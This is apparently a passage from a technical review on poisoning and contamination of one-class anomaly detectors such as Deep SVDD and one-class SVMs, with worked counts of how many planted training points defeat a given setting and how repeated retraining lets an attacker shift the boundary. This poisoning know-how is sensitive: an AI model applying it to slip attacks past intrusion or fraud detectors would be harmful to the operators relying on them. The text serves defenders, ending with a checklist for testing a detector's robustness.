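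How far the network goes in this direction depends on its flexibility and training time. In *Latent Outlier Exposure for Anomaly Detection with Contaminated Data*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2022) describe a common strategy of hoping that contamination is low and that the network will prioritize the normal majority.

### Collapse to a constant output

The network can also minimise either objective by mapping every input to the centre. All the distances are then zero, and the detector accepts everything. Both halves of the bound on ν still hold, because no point is outside the sphere and every point is on its boundary.

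Ruff and colleagues identify three ways this can happen, each with a precaution:

- **A trainable centre.** If training can move c, the network can set all its weights to zero and c can move to the resulting constant output. The user should fix c in advance, away from that output.
- **Bias terms.** A bias is a constant that a layer adds to its result. A network with biases can ignore its input and produce c from the biases alone, so the layers should have none.
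- **Bounded activation functions.** An activation function transforms a layer's output. One that levels off at a non-zero value, such as the sigmoid, can produce a nearly constant signal that works like a bias. The rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive ones alone, avoids this.

An input column that equals 1 for every connection also acts as a bias, so constant columns are worth dropping. The trainable offset in batch normalisation, a common rescaling step between layers, is a bias too.

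*Simple and Effective Prevention of Mode Collapse in Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) finds that Deep SVDD can collapse under certain conditions even with these precautions, and *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020) calls the choice of a safeguard a recurring question. A simple check is to feed the trained network random inputs. If most of them land inside the sphere, the network has probably collapsed, at least in part.

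### Raising the contamination step by step

Nkashama, Soltani and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness Evaluation of Deep Unsupervised Learning Algorithms for Intrusion Detection Systems*, trained six neural detectors on normal traffic mixed with 0%, 5%, 8% and 12% attacks. Deep SVDD was not among them. These are the average F1 scores, in percent, over 20 runs on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, a large set of simulated network traffic:

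| Detector | Basis of the anomaly score | 0% | 5% | 8% | 12% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUAD | Autoencoder that repeatedly reselects its training data by clustering | 67.5 | 56.5 | 51.3 | 43.7 |
| DAE | Autoencoder's reconstruction error | 63.0 | 53.1 | 45.3 | 42.0 |
| NeuTraLAD | Comparison of an input with learned transformations of it | 61.7 | 49.1 | 30.0 | 24.8 |
| ALAD | Reconstruction error in a generative adversarial network | 49.5 | 39.8 | 35.7 | 35.0 |
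| DAGMM | Estimated density of the autoencoder's output | 41.7 | 30.4 | 25.7 | 15.9 |
| DSEBM | Learned energy function | 32.9 | 32.5 | 32.3 | 31.8 |

DUAD scores highest at every level, although it loses more than a third of its F1 score. DSEBM's score hardly changes, but only because it was low to begin with. The scores for all six are also inflated, because the experimenters used labelled test data to choose the threshold with the best F1, and an operator without labels would probably do worse.

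The type of contamination matters as well as the amount. When 1% of the training data came from a botnet, the autoencoder's F1 score fell from 63% to 53%, and it no longer detected any botnet traffic. The loss of botnet detection would matter much more than the lower F1 score to an attacker who wants the detector to accept one particular kind of attack.

Results on the KDDCup data are harder to interpret. Most connections in that set are attacks, so Nkashama and colleagues swapped the labels to make the majority class normal, which made ordinary traffic the contamination. DSEBM held up best, falling from 96.7% to 92.5% at 12% contamination, while DAGMM fell from 93.8% to 40.7%.

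*Deep Learning for Network Anomaly Detection under Data Contamination* (Nkashama, Masakuna and colleagues, 2024) added a penalty to an autoencoder, λ‖z − c‖², where z is the compressed input and c is a centre, an idea borrowed from one-class methods. Training can safely adjust c here, because a constant z would make reconstruction impossible. At 12% contamination on NSL-KDD, a version of the KDDCup data without duplicates, the modified autoencoder scored 91.8% and the plain one 81.3%.

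The gain on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 is less certain. In the 2024 results, the modified autoencoder scores 42.0% and the plain one 23.4% at 12% contamination. However, the modified version's scores match the 2022 scores for the "DAE" to the decimal at all four contamination levels. The 2022 autoencoder already had a penalty on the size of z, which may explain part of the overlap.

Deep SVDD does appear in more recent work by the same group. Masakuna, Yacine and colleagues (2026), in *Self-contained Data Cleaning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, averaged F1 scores over a range of contamination levels for seven detectors. These are the results on network data before any cleaning:

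| Data | Deep SVDD | Best detector | Worst detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| CICIoT | 0.61 | 0.74 (DSEBM) | 0.22 (local outlier factor) |
| Revised IDS data | 0.50 | 0.88 (ALAD) | 0.24 (isolation forest) |
| Revised KDD data | 0.72 | 0.93 (autoencoder) | 0.18 (local outlier factor) |
| Kitsune | 0.60 | 0.62 (DSEBM) | 0.30 (local outlier factor) |

Deep SVDD falls between the extremes on all four. Local outlier factor, which compares a point's density with that of its neighbours, is the worst on three.

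A neural network is not necessarily a safer choice than a kernel method. Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, tested eleven detectors on data from a water-treatment testbed. They added attacks or noise to the training data, with up to one attack record for every ten normal ones. Deep SVDD was again absent, but the one-class SVM was included, with ν = 0.01:

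| Detector | F1, clean training data | Largest loss of F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder for sequences | 0.881 | 0.442 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.876 | 0.660 |
| Autoencoder | 0.867 | 0.302 |
| One-class SVM | 0.814 | 0.068 |
| Isolation forest | 0.733 | 0.000 |

The sequence autoencoder's performance fell most when randomly chosen attacks equal to only 1% of the normal data were added to the training set. The one-class SVM's lowest score was about 0.75, well above the lowest score of either autoencoder. The SVM's ν was far below the highest contamination, so ν cannot have kept all the attacks outside the boundary. But Ozbek and colleagues reset every detector's threshold on clean, labelled validation data, so the SVM's good result shows only that its scores still ranked most attacks usefully. The result also comes from a single dataset, and the sequence autoencoder had a different test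 split from the other detectors.

### Relabelling an assumed share of the data

Qiu and colleagues' latent outlier exposure takes an assumed contamination ratio α and uses suspected anomalies as examples of what to reject. It uses one loss for normal points and another for anomalies. For Deep SVDD these are d and 1/d, where d is the squared distance from the centre. The inverse loss comes from *Deep Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* (2019), which extended Deep SVDD to training sets with some labelled anomalies.

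For each small batch of training data, the method:

1. computes d − 1/d for every point;
2. labels the fraction α with the highest values as anomalies and the rest as normal;
3. updates the network once, using each point's assigned loss.

The next update starts with fresh labels, so an early mistake isn't necessarily permanent.

In the ten-point example with α = 0.1, the contaminating point at d = 4 has the highest value, 3.75, and gets the anomaly label. Its loss is 1/4 instead of 4, and the network can reduce it only by pushing the point away from the centre. The inverse loss also prevents a complete collapse onto the centre, where that loss would be infinite.

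This is the hard version. In the soft version, a suspected anomaly at squared distance d from the centre gets the average of the two losses, ½(d + 1/d). This average is smallest at d = 1, so training moves suspected anomalies towards a squared distance of 1, whether they start closer or farther away. That limits the harm if a suspected anomaly is normal, but it separates anomalies from normal data only if the normal data lie at squared distances below 1.

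Qiu and colleagues use Deep SVDD only for a two-dimensional illustration, because by 2022 they no longer considered it a competitive baseline. Their main image results use NeuTraLAD. With 10% contamination on CIFAR-10, its AUC fell from 95.7% to 91.3% when training ignored the contamination. Repeatedly removing suspected outliers raised it to 93.5%, and both versions of latent outlier exposure reached 94.9%.

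### When the assumed ratio is wrong

The ratio α fixes the share of training points treated as anomalies, whereas ν only sets an upper limit. With α = 0.05 and 1,000 clean training points, the method still treats about 50 normal points as anomalies in each pass through the data. If α is too low, the network keeps pulling the remaining anomalies towards the centre.

Qiu and colleagues tested mismatches between α and the true outlier ratio on CIFAR-10, with true ratios from 5% to 20%. When α was off by 5 percentage points, the hard version lost at most 1.4% of its performance, and it always did better than training that ignored contamination. It also always did better than removing suspected outliers when α was too low. The soft version was especially robust when α was too high, and did better than removal even when α was off by as much as 15 points.

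These results are encouraging for anyone with a rough estimate, but they don't cover contamination of 1% or 2%. Such low rates are also harder to handle with small batches. With 1% contamination, about half of random batches of 64 points contain no anomaly. If the method labels one point per batch as anomalous, it mislabels a normal point in at least those batches.

The hard version can also do harm. On surveillance video its AUC was lower than that of training that ignored contamination, at every level tested:

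| Training method | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore contamination | 85.2 | 76.0 | 66.6 |
| Remove suspects | 82.7 | 74.9 | 69.3 |
| Hard relabelling | 82.3 | 59.6 | 56.8 |
| Soft relabelling | 86.8 | 79.2 | 71.5 |

The pattern was milder on 30 tabular datasets with the correct ratio of 10%. With NeuTraLAD, hard relabelling had a lower F1 score than ignoring contamination on four of them, and soft relabelling did on one. Soft relabelling is therefore the safer default. The experimenters made the contamination for these tests by adding noise to anomalies from the test set, so relabelling may help less when future anomalies look nothing like the ones in the training data.

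### Training without a ratio

Kim, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *An Iterative Method for Unsupervised Robust Anomaly Detection under Data Contamination*, replace the quota with gradual weights. They first train a detector, such as Deep SVDD, with equal weights. They then give each point the weight

w = 1/(1 + exp(a(s − m)))

where s is the point's anomaly score, m is the median score and a sets how sharply the weight falls. The next round multiplies each point's loss by its weight. They report higher AUC for three kinds of detector, including Deep SVDD, across contamination ratios from 0.1% to 31.6%.

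The user doesn't have to supply a ratio, but the formula always gives a point with the median score a weight of ½, so half the data get a weight of ½ or less even when all of them are normal. Rare but legitimate activity can lose most of its influence.

Masakuna and colleagues remove suspected outliers before training the detector. They train an autoencoder for only ten epochs and record how much the similarity between each point and its reconstruction fluctuates. An isolation forest then picks out points with unusual fluctuations. On the revised IDS data, cleaning raised Deep SVDD's average F1 from 0.50 to 0.68, and on the revised KDD data from 0.72 to 0.83. In most cases it also helped Deep SVDD more than the weights from Kim and colleagues did. The gain on images is unclear, because the paper reports a gain of 0.03 for handwritten digits in one table and 0.20 in another.

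The cleaning step retains at least 90% of the normal points, but it removes some even from clean data. It also becomes unreliable above about 23% contamination, when anomalies are no longer rare enough to stand out. *Multi-Cue Anomaly Detection and Localization under Data Contamination* (2026) presents an image method that also reweights training points without requiring the contamination ratio, but it relies on a few labelled real anomalies.

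## Estimating how many planted points defeat a given setting

An attacker who can add training data chooses how many points to plant and where to put them. For a single training run, the bound on ν largely determines how many the attacker needs. Points planted outside the boundary count immediately toward the fraction of outliers that ν allows. Points planted well inside it get zero weight in that run and mainly help an attacker who can wait for several retrainings.

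### Using up the outlier budget

The effect is easiest to count for a detector that measures distance from a fixed centre and places its boundary so that νN training points lie outside. With 1,000 normal points and ν = 0.05, it rejects 50 of them. If an attacker adds 20 points far from the centre, the detector rejects 0.05 × 1,020 = 51 points, but 20 of those are the planted ones. Only 31 normal points stay outside, so the boundary must move outward to enclose the other 19.

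| Planted points | Budget νN | Normal points outside | Position of the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | Within the normal data |
| 20 | 51 | 31 | Farther out |
| 40 | 52 | 12 | Farther out still |
| 52 | 52.6 | 0 | At the farthest normal point |
| 53 | 52.65 | 0 | At the nearest planted point |

The boundary moves gradually until the planted points use up the budget of points allowed outside it, and then it jumps. With n normal points, the jump comes when the attacker has planted more than νn/(1 − ν) points. We divide by 1 − ν because each planted point also enlarges the budget slightly. For example, with 1,000 normal points and ν = 0.05, the jump comes at the 53rd planted point. If the planted points are ten times as far from the centre as the farthest normal point, the jump makes the radius ten times larger.

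An attacker with a particular target anomaly may need far fewer points, because he only has to move the boundary past the target. Any normal points that already lie farther out than the target reduce the number he must plant. If there are q of them, he needs at least (νn − q)/(1 − ν) planted points beyond the target. With q = 30 in the example, 22 planted points are enough.

The operator may well mistake the attack for an improvement, because 20 planted points lower the share of normal training points rejected from 5% to 3.1%. To withstand about 50 planted points, the detector has to reject about 50 normal points even when there is no attack.

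The count applies directly to a percentile threshold that an operator resets on unverified data, and to the radius search in Deep SVDD, which holds the centre and the network fixed. In a kernel detector, the planted points affect the scores as well as the threshold.

### Distant points lower the effective ν

Suppose an attacker plants j points with almost no similarity to anything else in the training set, and a one-class SVM with a Gaussian kernel rejects them all. Each planted point then has the maximum weight, 1/(νN), leaving a total weight of 1 − j/(νN) for the n normal points. Dividing the normal points' weights by this total gives the ordinary dual problem for the normal data alone, with a budget of νN − j instead of νN.

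The region around the normal data is therefore the one that a clean fit would produce at

ν′ = (νN − j)/n.

With 1,000 normal points, ν = 0.05 and 20 planted points, ν′ is 31/1,000, or 0.031. The operator set ν to 0.05 but gets the boundary that ν = 0.031 would give, as in the fixed-centre count.

A looser boundary helps the attacker only if the target is fairly similar to normal data. A target unlike anything in the training set scores almost zero, and the threshold is always above zero, so the attacker can get it accepted only by planting points close to it.

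### When the detector accepts the planted points

The detector rejects distant planted points only while there are few of them. An idealised case shows where this ends. Take a training set of N = 100 points, including the planted ones, with ν = 0.1, so that the budget is ten points and no point can have a weight above 0.1. Assume that:

- the normal points are nearly identical, with a similarity of 1 to one another;
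- the planted anomalies have a similarity of 0 to the normal points;
- the anomalies are either all identical or all unlike one another.

A point's score is then the total weight of its group, as in the earlier example with ten kinds of connection, and the solution makes these totals as equal as the cap allows.

Eight mutually distant anomalies and the normal data make nine groups, so equal shares of the weight would be 1/9, or about 0.11 each. The cap limits each anomaly to 0.1, which leaves 0.2 for the normal data. The normal points score 0.2, which is also the threshold, and the anomalies score 0.1 and fall outside. With ten anomalies, equal shares are 1/11, or about 0.09, which is below the cap. Every training point then scores 0.09, which is also the threshold, so the detector accepts all ten anomalies even though the setting allows ten points to fall outside.

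Fewer planted points are needed when the anomalies are identical, because their weights add together. With only two groups, the anomalies must hold half the total weight. Four copies can hold at most 0.4, which is too little, but six can hold the required 0.5.

| Planted anomalies | Their score | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, mutually distant | 0.10 | 0.20 | All rejected |
| 10, mutually distant | 0.09 | 0.09 | All accepted |
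| 4, identical | 0.40 | 0.60 | All rejected |
| 6, identical | 0.50 | 0.50 | All accepted |

Nine mutually distant anomalies, or five identical ones, land exactly on the boundary. In theory the detector accepts them, but in practice small numerical errors in the solver can determine whether it does.

An attacker can also combine c copies of the target with j other points, all unlike one another and the target. The detector then accepts the target once 2c + j reaches νN. A copy counts double because it moves weight from the normal data to the target, while an unrelated point only takes weight from the normal data. In this example, three copies and four unrelated points would be enough, but five copies alone would also work and require two fewer points.

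### Varied normal data make the attack cheaper

Real normal data are never this uniform, so we now allow for some spread by assuming that every normal point has the same average similarity s to the normal data, counting its similarity to itself. If the normal data have a total weight of W, each normal point scores sW instead of W, so the planted points need less weight to match it. The detector accepts identical anomalies once their number m reaches νN × s/(1 + s), and mutually distant ones once m reaches νN − 1/s.

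For N = 100 and ν = 0.1, counting points on the boundary as accepted, the attacker needs:

| Average similarity s | Identical anomalies | Mutually distant anomalies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 8 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 6 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 1 |

At s = 0.1, one planted point is enough, even though the budget allows ten. The normal data in the earlier narrow-kernel example, which had ten unrelated kinds of connection, have this value of s. An operator can estimate s by averaging the kernel values over all pairs of training points, but the estimate is only a guide because average similarity varies from point to point in real data.

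### Enough copies always succeed

Even without these assumptions, a detector trained on more than νN copies of the target has to accept it, whatever the kernel and the rest of the data. Identical points have identical scores, so the detector accepts or rejects all the copies together, and under the bound from Schölkopf and colleagues it can reject at most νN training points. This leaves aside the degenerate case where the threshold is zero.

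Since the copies count towards N, the number that guarantees success is again anything above νn/(1 − ν):

| ν | Copies needed with 1,000 clean points | Copies needed with 50,000 clean points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 11 | 506 |
| 0.05 | 53 | 2,632 |
| 0.10 | 112 | 5,556 |

These are upper limits on the number of copies the attacker needs to plant. Under the idealised assumptions, about half as many are enough, and even fewer if the normal data vary.

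SVDD has the same limit if the operator sets C = 1/(νN). If C stays fixed at 0.1, 11 copies of an attack are enough to defeat it, however much clean data the operator adds.

An attacker who plants copies of a point doesn't need to know the training data, the kernel or even ν, as long as he can send enough copies. The cost of sending them depends on the application. Repeating a network connection is nearly free, while repeating a large purchase on a stolen card is expensive and may draw attention before the detector is next trained.

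### Bhargava's estimate of the attacker's effort

Bhargava (2019), in the Purdue University doctoral dissertation *Adversarial Anomaly Detection*, approaches the same question from the defender's side, asking how many planted points one should expect an unknown attack to need. Her attacker wants the detector to accept one target anomaly. He can't change the target without defeating his purpose (a thief who wants to make a large purchase gains nothing by making a small one), but he can create fake data points.

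She considers two levels of knowledge. An attacker with perfect knowledge has the training data and the fitted detector's parameters. An attacker with limited knowledge has the same parameters but knows only the distribution of the training data. The second attacker is still well informed. With a Gaussian kernel, the fitted parameters include the support vectors, which are training points.

Bhargava argues that an attacker needs to plant no more than ν points, which makes sense if one reads ν there as the budget νN. Suppose the detector already leaves as many points outside the boundary as ν allows, and the attacker adds one that is more of an outlier than the target. The number outside can't grow, so the boundary has to move to include at least one point that it used to exclude. By repeating this, the attacker eventually gets the target accepted. If the detector is leaving out fewer points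 than ν allows, the attacker first has to fill the rest of that allowance.

She also estimates the expected number of planted points needed as νN minus the number of normal points likely to lie farther out than the target. This is the fixed-centre count without the small correction for the planted points increasing N. To estimate how many normal points lie farther out, she assumes that the points' distances from the hyperplane follow a normal distribution.

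### What her tests found

Bhargava trained one-class SVMs on 700 normal points from each of several data sets and attacked them in two ways. The heuristic attack follows the argument above and plants points farther from the hyperplane than the target. The optimised attack starts a planted point at the target, calculates which small move would raise the target's score most, makes that move and refits the detector. It repeats this until the score stops rising, then plants another point if the detector still rejects the target.

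With the Gaussian kernel, the optimised attack needed 4 points on average (0.6% of the training data) and the heuristic attack needed 6.3 (0.9%). Results for the other kernels were similar, at 3.4 and 9.9 points for the linear kernel and 8.7 and 9.4 for a polynomial one, although those detectors had higher values of ν, from 0.03 to 0.08.

These are the Gaussian-kernel results for the optimised attack. The five rows after the card data are types of attack in KDDCup 1999, and each average covers ten targets.

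| Data | ν | Budget for 700 points | Planted points needed, average | False-alarm rate before | False-alarm rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card fraud | 0.01 | 7 | 2.4 | 1.1% | 0.8% |
| Back | 0.02 | 14 | 2.7 | 1.2% | 1.0% |
| Ipsweep | 0.02 | 14 | 4.2 | 1.6% | 1.5% |
| Nmap | 0.02 | 14 | 4.9 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Neptune | 0.02 | 14 | 3.1 | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Teardrop | 0.02 | 14 | 3.7 | 1.2% | 0.9% |
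| Yahoo service metrics | 0.01 | 7 | 3.3 | 0.9% | 0.8% |
| Thyroid disease | 0.01 | 7 | 5.0 | 1.0% | 0.9% |
| CICIDS2017 traffic | 0.01 | 7 | 5.9 | 1.0% | 5% |

The false-alarm rate fell on seven of the nine datasets, stayed the same on one, and rose on CICIDS2017. The CICIDS2017 figure may be a misprint for 0.5%, since Bhargava describes the rate as falling. The falls are small. A drop of 0.3 percentage points means two fewer false alarms among 700 normal points, so an operator would be unlikely to notice the attack from the alert rate.

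Bhargava also varied ν and found that the attacker needs more points as ν rises. This agrees with the calculations above, where a higher ν enlarges the budget and lowers the maximum weight of each planted point. The trend doesn't appear when comparing data sets, though, since the attack needed an average of 4.2 points on the four with ν = 0.01 and 3.7 on the five with ν = 0.02. The target's distance from the boundary evidently matters too, and Bhargava notes that a single planted point can be enough when the target is close to the boundary.

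An attack is more reliable when it is designed for its specific aim. Bhargava tried the method that Biggio and his co-authors had designed to raise the overall error of a two-class SVM. It got every target accepted on the credit card data but only one in ten on the nmap and CICIDS2017 data, whereas her own attack always succeeded. A defender who tests a detector only against attacks on overall accuracy could easily overestimate its security.

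A poster summarising the work, *Poisoning Attacks Against SVM based Anomaly Detection Techniques* (Bhargava and Clifton, 2019), gives the attacker's share of the training data as 0.01%. With 700 training points, that would be less than a tenth of one point. The dissertation's average for the optimised attack across all three kernels is 0.76%, so the poster probably writes a fraction of about 0.01 (1%) as 0.01%.

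### How well her bound holds

I think Bhargava's argument, which she calls an informal proof, is right about the size of the attacker's effort but wrong as a general guarantee. The lesser problem is the correction for the growth of N, which raises the limit from 14 points to 15 when there are 700 clean points and ν = 0.02.

The larger problem is that the argument depends on the planted points remaining worse outliers than the target after the detector is refitted, which may not be true with a Gaussian kernel. In the idealised case, ten anomalies that are far from one another each gain enough weight to support their own acceptance, while a target that resembles none of them still scores zero. After the attacker has used the whole budget, the detector accepts all the planted points but still rejects the target, and adding more points of the same kind wouldn't help.

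One of her results seems to exceed the limit. With the Gaussian kernel, getting all the targets in a data set accepted took 1.14% of the training data on average, but 4.2% in the worst case. The worst case is about 29 points, and the budget in these tests was never more than about 15, even counting the planted points. If the 4.2% refers to the optimised attack, it doesn't contradict the proposition, which covers only points farther out than the target. But it would mean that the optimisation sometimes found a poor attack, since 15 copies of a target would have been certain to work.

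The cap does hold for an attacker who plants copies, where it follows directly from the bound on ν. For 700 clean points, the attacker needs at most 8 copies at ν = 0.01 and 15 at ν = 0.02. The idealised calculation with identical normal points gives 4 and 8. All five averages at ν = 0.02 are well below 8, as expected for normal data with some spread. At ν = 0.01, two of the four averages are above 4, so either those data don't fit the assumptions or the optimisation missed an attack that needs fewer points.

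The figure of four points does not carry over to larger training sets. Bhargava's budgets were small because her training sets were small, and she chose each ν so that the detector flagged every target before the attack. With a million clean records and ν = 0.02, an attacker needs 20,409 copies to guarantee success. Someone who can flood a network could easily plant that many, but creating that many fake customers would be much harder.

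### Planting attacks in bulk

Zhang and colleagues planted real attack traces in the training data of their system-call detector and compared ways of choosing them. Planting the traces farthest from the existing boundary always did the most damage. It cut accuracy to 0.5, the level of guessing, with fewer than one malicious trace for every ten benign ones. Planting the nearest traces first did no visible harm until their number passed a threshold, which varied between applications and attacks. A third method, which optimised the choice of traces, gave erratic results and did worse than the researchers expected.

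This result is consistent with a limited allowance for outliers, since points far outside the boundary use up the allowance and the boundary can then fail suddenly. However, Zhang and colleagues don't report ν, so readers can't check the threshold against νN. The test also seems to have been close to planting copies. For one type of attack they had only 91 traces, and a balanced test set would use about 83 of them, leaving about 8. The smallest dose they tested required about 37 malicious traces, so many of the planted ones must have been repeats, test traces or traces of other attacks.

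The one-class SVM that held up well in the tests by Ozbek and colleagues looks like a counterexample. They trained it on a sample of 50,000 records, which gave it a budget of 500 outliers. If they drew the sample after adding the attacks, it contained roughly 4,500 attacks at the highest contamination level, and the detector's own boundary must have accepted at least 4,000 of them.

The reported F1 doesn't reflect that boundary because the threshold was reset on clean data. The attacker was also much weaker than Bhargava's, picking attack records at random or taking those closest to the average of the normal data. F1 also measures detection over all attacks, not whether one particular target is detected.

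### A check for the defender

An operator can use the same arithmetic before trusting a setting:

1. Compute the budget νN, and the number of copies that guarantees acceptance, νn/(1 − ν), rounded up.
2. Estimate how many records an outsider could add to the training data before the next fit. The relevant number is records, not people or addresses, since one sender may contribute thousands.
3. If the second number is higher than the first, the attacker can get any record he is able to send accepted, and there is no need for further tests.
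4. If it is lower, retrain with simulated additions to find out how much lower the real limit is.

For example, an intrusion detector might learn from 50,000 connections a week with ν = 0.01. The budget is 500, and 506 copies of an attack are certain to defeat the setting. A single host that opens ten connections a minute can send that many in under an hour, so the setting offers no protection if outsiders' connections enter the training data unfiltered. Raising ν to 0.05 would increase the time to about four and a half hours, but would leave up to 5% of normal training data outside the boundary.

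Retraining is worth the trouble if outsiders can contribute only about 200 connections a week, because the outcome is then less obvious. That is below 506, but the idealised formula gives a limit of 84 copies if the average similarity among normal connections is 0.2.

To run the simulation, the operator chooses targets, such as known attacks that the detector currently flags. For each target, the operator adds copies to the training data one at a time, up to the number an outsider could contribute, and after each addition refits the detector and checks whether it now accepts the target. The test is worth repeating with slightly altered copies, in case the training pipeline drops duplicates, and with unrelated outliers, which can be enough to get targets near the boundary accepted. If the real pipeline derives the feature scaling or kernel width from the training data, each refit should recompute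 them, because planted points affect those too.

The operator should record the lowest number found for any target. Averages like Bhargava's are useful for comparing detectors, but an attacker with several exploits will use whichever is easiest to get accepted. The operator should also record the false-alarm rate at each step. If that rate falls or stays level, as it usually did in Bhargava's tests, the alert rate won't reveal the attack.

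A successful simulation proves that the setting can be defeated with that many points. A failed one doesn't prove that it can't, because a better choice of points might have worked. Finding the true minimum is hard even in simpler problems. Gupta, Prabhu S and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, studied an attacker who can only change the labels of training points. They proved that finding a data set's exact robustness for a given test point is NP-complete, even for linear classifiers, which means that no known method solves every case efficiently. They compute lower and upper bounds instead. Their result doesn't carry over directly to added points and one-class detectors, but a defender here also has to work with bounds. Simulation and the copy count give only upper bounds on how many points an attacker needs, so neither gives a number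 of planted points that is certain to be harmless.

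## Protecting a detector that is retrained on what it accepts

An attacker who can wait for several retrainings can shift the detector's boundary without exhausting the outlier budget. Many detectors retrain on new data but add only the points they currently accept, which keeps obvious anomalies out of the training set. The attacker can still plant points just inside the boundary, on the side nearest his target anomaly. The detector accepts them, and at the next retraining they can pull the centre of the accepted region towards them, moving the boundary as well. He can then plant the next points a little farther out, and eventually the region may reach the target.

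No value of ν filters these points out, because ν limits how many training points the detector may leave outside its boundary, and the planted points are inside it. A higher ν shrinks the region, so each step is shorter and the attacker needs more steps to reach the target, but the attacker can still plant points at the region's edge.

### How far a planted point moves the centre

The calculation is simplest for a detector that accepts everything within a fixed radius r of the mean of its training data. The attacker does best to plant each point at distance r from the current mean, in the direction of the target, because the detector would reject a point farther out and a closer one would shift the mean less.

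Suppose the detector starts with n points and never discards any. The first planted point moves the mean by r/(n + 1). The second moves it by r/(n + 2), because the average now covers one more point. After m planted points the centre has moved by

r × (1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/(n + m)) ≈ r ln((n + m)/n).

If the training set has a fixed size n and each new point replaces one at the mean, every planted point moves the centre by r/n, however many came before it. After m planted points, the centre has moved by rm/n.

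With n = 1,000, an attacker needs about 19,100 planted points to move the centre by 3r if the detector keeps all its data, but only 3,000 if it replaces old points. Moving the centre by each further r multiplies the size of the training set by about 2.7 when the detector keeps everything, and takes another 1,000 planted points when it replaces old ones.

Barreno and his co-authors observed in 2006 that a smaller radius forces the attacker to use more points. If a target lies 2 units from the centre and the radius is 1, the centre has to move 1 unit, or one radius. With a radius of 0.5, it has to move 1.5 units, or three radii. Halving the radius therefore raises the number of points needed from 1,000 to 3,000 with replacement, and from about 1,700 to 19,100 without replacement. A smaller radius also increases false alarms.

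### Origins of the analysis

The first of these results grew out of a virus detector that Nelson and his colleagues built to identify infected computers from their outgoing email. Nelson (2010) describes it in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*. Its first stage was a one-class SVM trained on normal messages, and the designers never considered that the training data might contain malicious ones. Nelson then set out to measure how hard it is to mislead such a detector. He studied a sphere with a fixed radius because it was easier to analyse than a one-class SVM, and he hoped to extend the results later.

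Nelson and Joseph published the analysis in 2006. *Attacking a Hypersphere Learner* (Joseph, Nelson and colleagues, 2019) credits that paper and Nelson's 2005 master's thesis with the first treatment of the problem. In this model, the attacker knows everything about the detector and supplies all the new data once the attack starts, and the detector keeps every point it accepts.

Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, use the same model to study retraining in batches. All the points planted between two retrainings must fit inside the same boundary, so no number of them can move the centre by a full radius. An attacker limited to T retrainings can therefore move it by less than T radii. Planting everything in the first batch is a poor strategy, because the extra points make the mean harder to move later. The best strategy enlarges the training set by the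 same factor at each retraining.

Nelson gives the resulting cost. To move the centre by d radii in T retrainings, the attacker needs at least n × ((1 − d/T)^(−T) − 1) points. For a shift of 3r with n = 1,000, this works out as follows:

| Retrainings available | Planted points needed |
|---|---|
| 3 or fewer | Impossible |
| 4 | 255,000 |
| 10 | 34,400 |
| 100 | 20,000 |
| One after every point | 19,100 |

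Retraining less often therefore seriously hinders an attacker who is short of time, if the detector keeps all its data. With a training set of fixed size, it only slows him down. If he can fill the whole set between retrainings, he moves the centre by one radius each time, and 3,000 points over three retrainings are enough.

A detector that never discards data also resists legitimate change. Suppose normal behaviour shifts to a new average, still within the accepted region. A mean over 1,000 old points needs 9,000 new ones to move 90% of the way there, and a mean over a million old points needs nine million. If each new point replaces the oldest, a mean over 1,000 points needs only 900 new ones. Kloft and Laskov (2012), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, conclude that keeping everything defeats the purpose of retraining. Their analysis covers training sets of fixed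 size.

### Which old point to replace

When a new point arrives, a detector with a full training set has to drop something. Kloft and Laskov consider four rules:

- **Average-out** subtracts a notional point at the mean. The detector needs to store only the centre.
- **Random-out** removes a point at random.
- **Oldest-out** removes the oldest point, which gives the familiar rolling window.
- **Nearest-out** removes the point closest to the new one, to preserve variety.

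Average-out gives the rm/n formula. Random-out gives the same result on average, because the expected position of a randomly chosen point is the mean. Oldest-out is worse for the defender, although Kloft and Laskov treat it as essentially equivalent. The oldest points lag behind the moving centre, so removing them makes the centre move faster. The first n planted points move it by about 1.7r, compared with r under average-out, and each further n points move it by about 2r.

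These are the approximate numbers of planted points needed with n = 1,000 when the attacker supplies all the new data:

| Shift | Keep everything | Average-out or random-out | Oldest-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06r | 62 | 60 | 58 |
| 0.18r | 197 | 180 | 166 |
| 1r | 1,720 | 1,000 | 690 |
| 3r | 19,100 | 3,000 | 1,670 |

Nearest-out looks safer, because a point planted near the edge should replace another point near the edge and so change the mean very little. To test this, Kloft and Laskov simulated an attacker who finds, for each existing point, where a new point would replace it and move the centre most, then plants a point at the best of these locations. The simulation started with 100 normal points in 2 to 100 dimensions, and the attacker planted 500.

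The centre still moved in proportion to the number of planted points, and it moved faster in higher dimensions. Nearest-out was about as resistant as keeping everything when there were few dimensions, but less resistant than average-out when there were many. This is probably because points in a high-dimensional space tend to be far apart, so even the nearest neighbour of a planted point can lie well behind it.

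### Real exploits need only a small shift

Kloft and Laskov tested the attack on web traffic recorded over ten days at a German research institute, Fraunhofer FIRST. They drew 2,950 normal requests from a total of 145,069 and generated 69 attacks from 20 exploits with Metasploit, a security-testing toolkit. The detector compared requests by the three-byte sequences they contained. On clean data, it scored 0.987 out of 1 on a measure of detection at false-alarm rates below 1%.

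The attacker has to send a valid web request, so he cannot simply choose a point in this feature space. Finding the request that best matches a desired point is NP-hard, so Kloft and Laskov approximated the best match by joining pieces of normal requests. An attacker can hide the result in the body of a request whose type doesn't need one, since the server ignores that body, but such requests can become conspicuously long.

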